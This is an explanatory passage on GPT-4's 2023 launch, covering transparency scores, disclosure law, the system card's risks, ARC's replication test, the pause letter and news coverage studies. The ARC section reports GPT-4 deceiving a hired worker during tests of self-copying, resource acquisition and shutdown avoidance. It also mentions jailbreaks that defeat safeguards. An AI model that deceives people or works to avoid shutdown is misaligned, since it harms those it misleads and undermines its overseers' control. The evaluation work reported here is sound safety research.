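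Little had improved on the matters that OpenAI withheld in 2023. The company earned at most three of the 34 points for the data, computing and other resources behind o3, and none for basic information about the model itself. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's description of o3's data, which lists information from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, but the scorers gave no point for it.

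OpenAI did better on risk, as one of only four companies out of 13 that tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. But Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. OpenAI had at least published contamination figures for each of GPT-4's exams, so its later reporting on this point seems to have got worse.

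IBM scored 95 and earned every point on data, computing and other resources. It even disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies largely choose how open to be, though they accept that lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure. IBM shows that such disclosure is possible, but it is a less convincing guide to what OpenAI would lose by doing the same. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask how a supplier built its model. Also, the developers thought to use the most compute disclose the least about it.

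### Disclosure rules in 2025 and 2026

Companies that let people download their models often keep the training data secret too. In August 2026, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Exceptions outside that group include a Swiss public consortium, which released its model's data and training code along with the weights.

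The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties to follow a year later. OpenAI has signed the accompanying Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply and encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation. One of the index's leaders helped to write the code. California has also passed a transparency law for the most advanced models.

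Wan and colleagues expect the European summaries to make training data less secret, but note that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure from model developers. A company launching a model in Europe today could still leave the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its public report, as OpenAI did in 2023.

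## How the risks were presented to the public

OpenAI published the system card with the technical report on launch day, so reporters could read about the dangers alongside the exam scores. The card covered everyday faults, such as made-up facts, as well as a test of whether the model could act and copy itself without human help, which gave reporters material for several quite different stories.

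### The risks in the system card

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 for red-teaming, in which people try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind, and that the exercise did not cover every danger.

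Many of the most alarming examples in the card came from an early version of GPT-4 that had not finished safety training, and OpenAI had picked them to illustrate particular harms. A subscriber using GPT-4 on 14 March would not usually have seen such responses.

GPT-4's hallucinations could be more convincing than those of earlier models because it wrote in an authoritative tone and surrounded them with accurate detail. This added to the risk of over-reliance, where people trust a model too much and stop checking its output. Early studies suggested that cautious wording might make the problem worse, because users came to trust a model that seemed careful. People could also use GPT-4 to mislead others deliberately. Testers thought it could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, though its factual mistakes made it less useful where reliability mattered.

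OpenAI said the launch version of GPT-4 still reinforced stereotypes. Some versions of the model tended to hedge when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Training a model to refuse can prevent some offensive answers, but it creates a new unfairness if the model will demean one group and not another. OpenAI had concentrated on stereotypes and done less testing of what would happen if people used GPT-4 to allocate jobs or other opportunities. Its rules prohibited using the model for high-risk government decisions, such as in policing and asylum cases.

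The privacy risk came from GPT-4's ability to combine pieces of information. It might have learned personal details from public web pages, and with outside data it could help someone identify a person. OpenAI said it had removed personal information from the training data "where feasible" and trained the model to reject requests for this kind of help.

GPT-4 could draft phishing emails and explain some flaws in short pieces of code, but it did poorly at turning those flaws into working attacks. OpenAI found it no better than existing tools for exploiting weaknesses or moving around a network.

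Testers looked at the risks from nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 saved several hours of research without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was that GPT-4 would make obscure public information easier for non-experts to find and understand. The testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. Anyone building such a weapon would also need materials and equipment that are hard to obtain. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for this purpose, so the hours saved show that it made research more convenient but are little evidence of how likely an attack was.

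OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to strengthen the safeguards. One copy of the model compared replies with a written set of rules, and OpenAI used the results as an extra reward signal in training for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. On a public set of test prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Users could still get round the safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat them. OpenAI had designed and tested most of the protections in English.

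According to the card, OpenAI also feared that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI developers and lower safety standards, so it asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect that risk. They predicted that the risk would be lower if OpenAI waited another six months, or if it publicized the model less than it had GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it released GPT-4 in March. It argued that keeping quiet has limited effect when a model has new abilities that are easy for people to use. The card doesn't give the size of the predicted effects, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI could have reduced the risk by waiting.

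### The Alignment Research Center's test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could act and copy itself independently. Beth Barnes, who led the team, discussed the work in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk in June 2023. She said that most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide when to use them, but that a system that sought power and could operate without people would not have that limit. ARC wanted someone to check for this before a company released a model.

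ARC's threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself, for example by setting up a copy on a new server and earning the money to pay for it. It assumed nobody would try to stop the model, which made the threshold easier to reach and the test more cautious.

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The team investigated whether this system could make money and set up more copies if it had a cloud server, a small budget and an account with a language model service. They tested GPT-4 separately on the hardest steps, such as installing another language model on a new server. When it failed, the team considered whether slightly different tools would have helped, supplied them and tried again.

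GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. During testing, the model deceived a hired worker. Barnes was impressed by how quickly it understood a complicated arrangement of servers and programs, but it was poor at applying what it knew. It could describe a phishing campaign in detail, then try to send the email before building the website it linked to.

People gave GPT-4 a good deal of help. It had no good way to use the internet, so a person carried out its browsing commands. The testers sometimes chose the best of several actions it proposed, or corrected its hallucinations, to see whether it would succeed without those errors. Its failure despite this help makes the result more reassuring.

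ARC's tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself had limits. ARC could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on the tasks being tested, which might have improved its performance. It also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer prompts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI said ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge these abilities reliably. In March 2023, the evidence supported only the conclusion that earlier versions had failed preliminary tests, not that GPT-4 was unable to copy itself.

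ARC's team later became a separate organisation, METR. Its website dates *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), a notice about the GPT-4 tests, to 17 March, three days after the launch. Barnes has since written that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) continued the team's work and named the abilities being tested "autonomous replication and adaptation".

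### A product, a power or a distraction

*Is GPT-4 the dawn of true artificial intelligence?*, an episode of The Economist's science podcast Babbage, presented GPT-4 as a better product with known faults. The programme's description called GPT-4 an upgrade with "even more incredible abilities", then warned about its hallucinations and out-of-date knowledge. One guest, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, doubted that such models would matter much in the longer history of machine intelligence, though he expected them to affect everyone's lives.

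VentureBeat reported that Altman admitted over the weekend after the launch to being "a little bit scared" of the technology. But he said the problem he tried to caution people about most was hallucination.

Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, wrote in issue 321 of his newsletter *Import AI* that GPT-4 was "more interesting to me as a political artifact than a technical artifact". He compared it to a huge refinery owned by an early oil company, because a single private company controlled a system that could affect the economy and education. He expected a political reaction like the one against the oil companies. He also argued that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do, so people would discover many of its uses and misuses only after release.

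Clark backed this up with figures from James Phillips, a former science adviser to the British prime minister. Phillips estimated that the UK public sector had fewer than 1,000 top-specification AI chips, and that one Californian lab was using at least 25 times that computing capacity to train a single model. Outsiders could not check the comparison because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's hardware.

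The same issue of the newsletter contained evidence that this control might not last. Stanford researchers had used answers from an older OpenAI model to train Alpaca, a much smaller system, for about $600. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. Because others can cheaply imitate some of an older model's abilities, Clark's concern about concentrated power applies best to the newest and most expensive models.

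Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought that dramatic warnings helped the companies. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper she co-wrote, argued that language models stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Days after GPT-4's release, she told an online event that companies were building ever larger models and "sort of ignoring" the risks the paper had described. She told Marketplace that talk of AI taking over the world was "a large distraction and a sales technique". A company's warning that its product might end the world also advertises the product's power and draws attention away from harms such as misinformation and racist output.

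This criticism fits Altman's remark about being scared better than it fits the system card. Most of the card's main subjects were harms that people could already experience or cause with existing models. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 had failed ARC's test, a result that would not help it market the model as unstoppable. But Bender's argument is partly about attention, and a small section of a long document can dominate a news story. She has not changed her mind. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her calling the companies' warnings a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

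### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, a week after the launch, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit.

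The letter cited OpenAI's own recent statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now." Their proposal was closer to the safety evaluation Barnes wanted before a lab trained a much larger model, and further from the delay that OpenAI's forecasters had considered, because the signatories were not asking OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.

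More than 1,000 people had signed the call for a pause by 29 March, according to *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023). The total later passed 30,000. Marcus, an early signatory, doubted that GPT-4 was a great step towards human-like intelligence but still supported a pause in training its successors.

Some researchers cited in the letter objected to it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors, who said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. This was a serious practical problem, and OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's size and computing power made it worse. Mitchell also thought the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk had signed the letter.

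Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that the campaign was not aimed at one company. He said people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, argued in her work that existing AI could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, so a catastrophe would not require human-level intelligence.

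In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Mitchell and their colleagues said the harms were "real and present" and came from people and companies using automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus instead on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. The letter also included calls for audits, legal liability and ways of identifying AI-generated material, so the two sides agreed on more policies than their language suggested. They disagreed mainly about whether future systems justified stopping work now.

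Altman later endorsed the more dramatic kind of warning. Goudarzi (2023) reported that on 30 May, Altman and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not call for a pause.

### What news coverage was usually like

British headlines in this period leaned towards warnings. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI and ChatGPT from UK news media between January and May 2023 and sorted them by themes that emerged as they read. They found that the headlines were contradictory, presenting AI as both a possible solution to social problems and an imminent danger. Only a minority concerned positive uses, and the researchers judged that coverage was often sensationalised. Headlines are a limited guide to articles, however, since a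 careful story can have an alarming headline.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined the full text of 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, including the Guardian's. The articles came from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Software labelled words in each sentence about AI by the kind of situation they described, such as a warning or a risk. The researchers then used the labels related to danger to compare the two periods. Two people also read a random sample of 400 sentences with such labels and recorded whether AI was the source of the danger.

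| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related share of all labels | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Sampled sentences with AI as the danger, first reader | 35% | 64% |
| Sampled sentences with AI as the danger, second reader | 31% | 67.5% |

The biggest change was in the number of articles. Ryazanov and colleagues report a tenfold rise in attention in their abstract, but their monthly averages show a rise of a little over sixfold. Combining the first two rows gives about 50 articles a month with danger-related language before ChatGPT and about 377 after. A regular reader would have seen many more warnings even if the typical article had stayed the same.

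The typical article changed less dramatically, and more than half of the later articles still had no danger-related language in their sentences about AI. The share of articles with such language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, but part of that rise may have occurred because articles mentioned AI more often, which gave each one more chances to include it. This problem does not affect the rise in the share of labels or the sentence sample. In the sample, vague threats with no specific harm roughly doubled, as did AI's overall role as the source of danger. The sample's percentages apply only to sentences that contained danger-related language, so they do not mean that two-thirds of all coverage presented AI as a threat.

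The study ends on 31 May 2023 and does not separate GPT-4's launch from ChatGPT's success, the open letter or the extinction statement. It also does not claim that ChatGPT caused the changes.

Research on other countries gives a less negative account of the press. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that journalists did more than repeat the industry's hype, and often reported uncertainty and power struggles between companies, governments and citizens. But all three newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable, even when they left its effects open, and compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argued that this sense of inevitability served big technology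 companies' interests, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who opposed the way companies were introducing AI. The university's account does not give the number of articles studied, and the study included no British newspaper.

None of this research can show how Hern presented GPT-4. Roe and Perkins describe British headlines as a group. Ryazanov and colleagues included the Guardian but did not collect bylines, so their averages cannot separate his work from his colleagues'.

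### Hern and AI risk since 2023

In early 2026, nearly three years after GPT-4's launch, Hern, by then at The Economist, was a guest on a Babbage episode called "AI catastrophe could be around the corner", with Adam Beaumont and Jade Leung of Britain's AI Security Institute. In its description of the episode, The Economist said that developers appeared to be putting speed ahead of safety, and that evidence was growing that models were becoming more capable of deceit. It also asked whether a catastrophe was imminent. It did not attribute any of these views to Hern.
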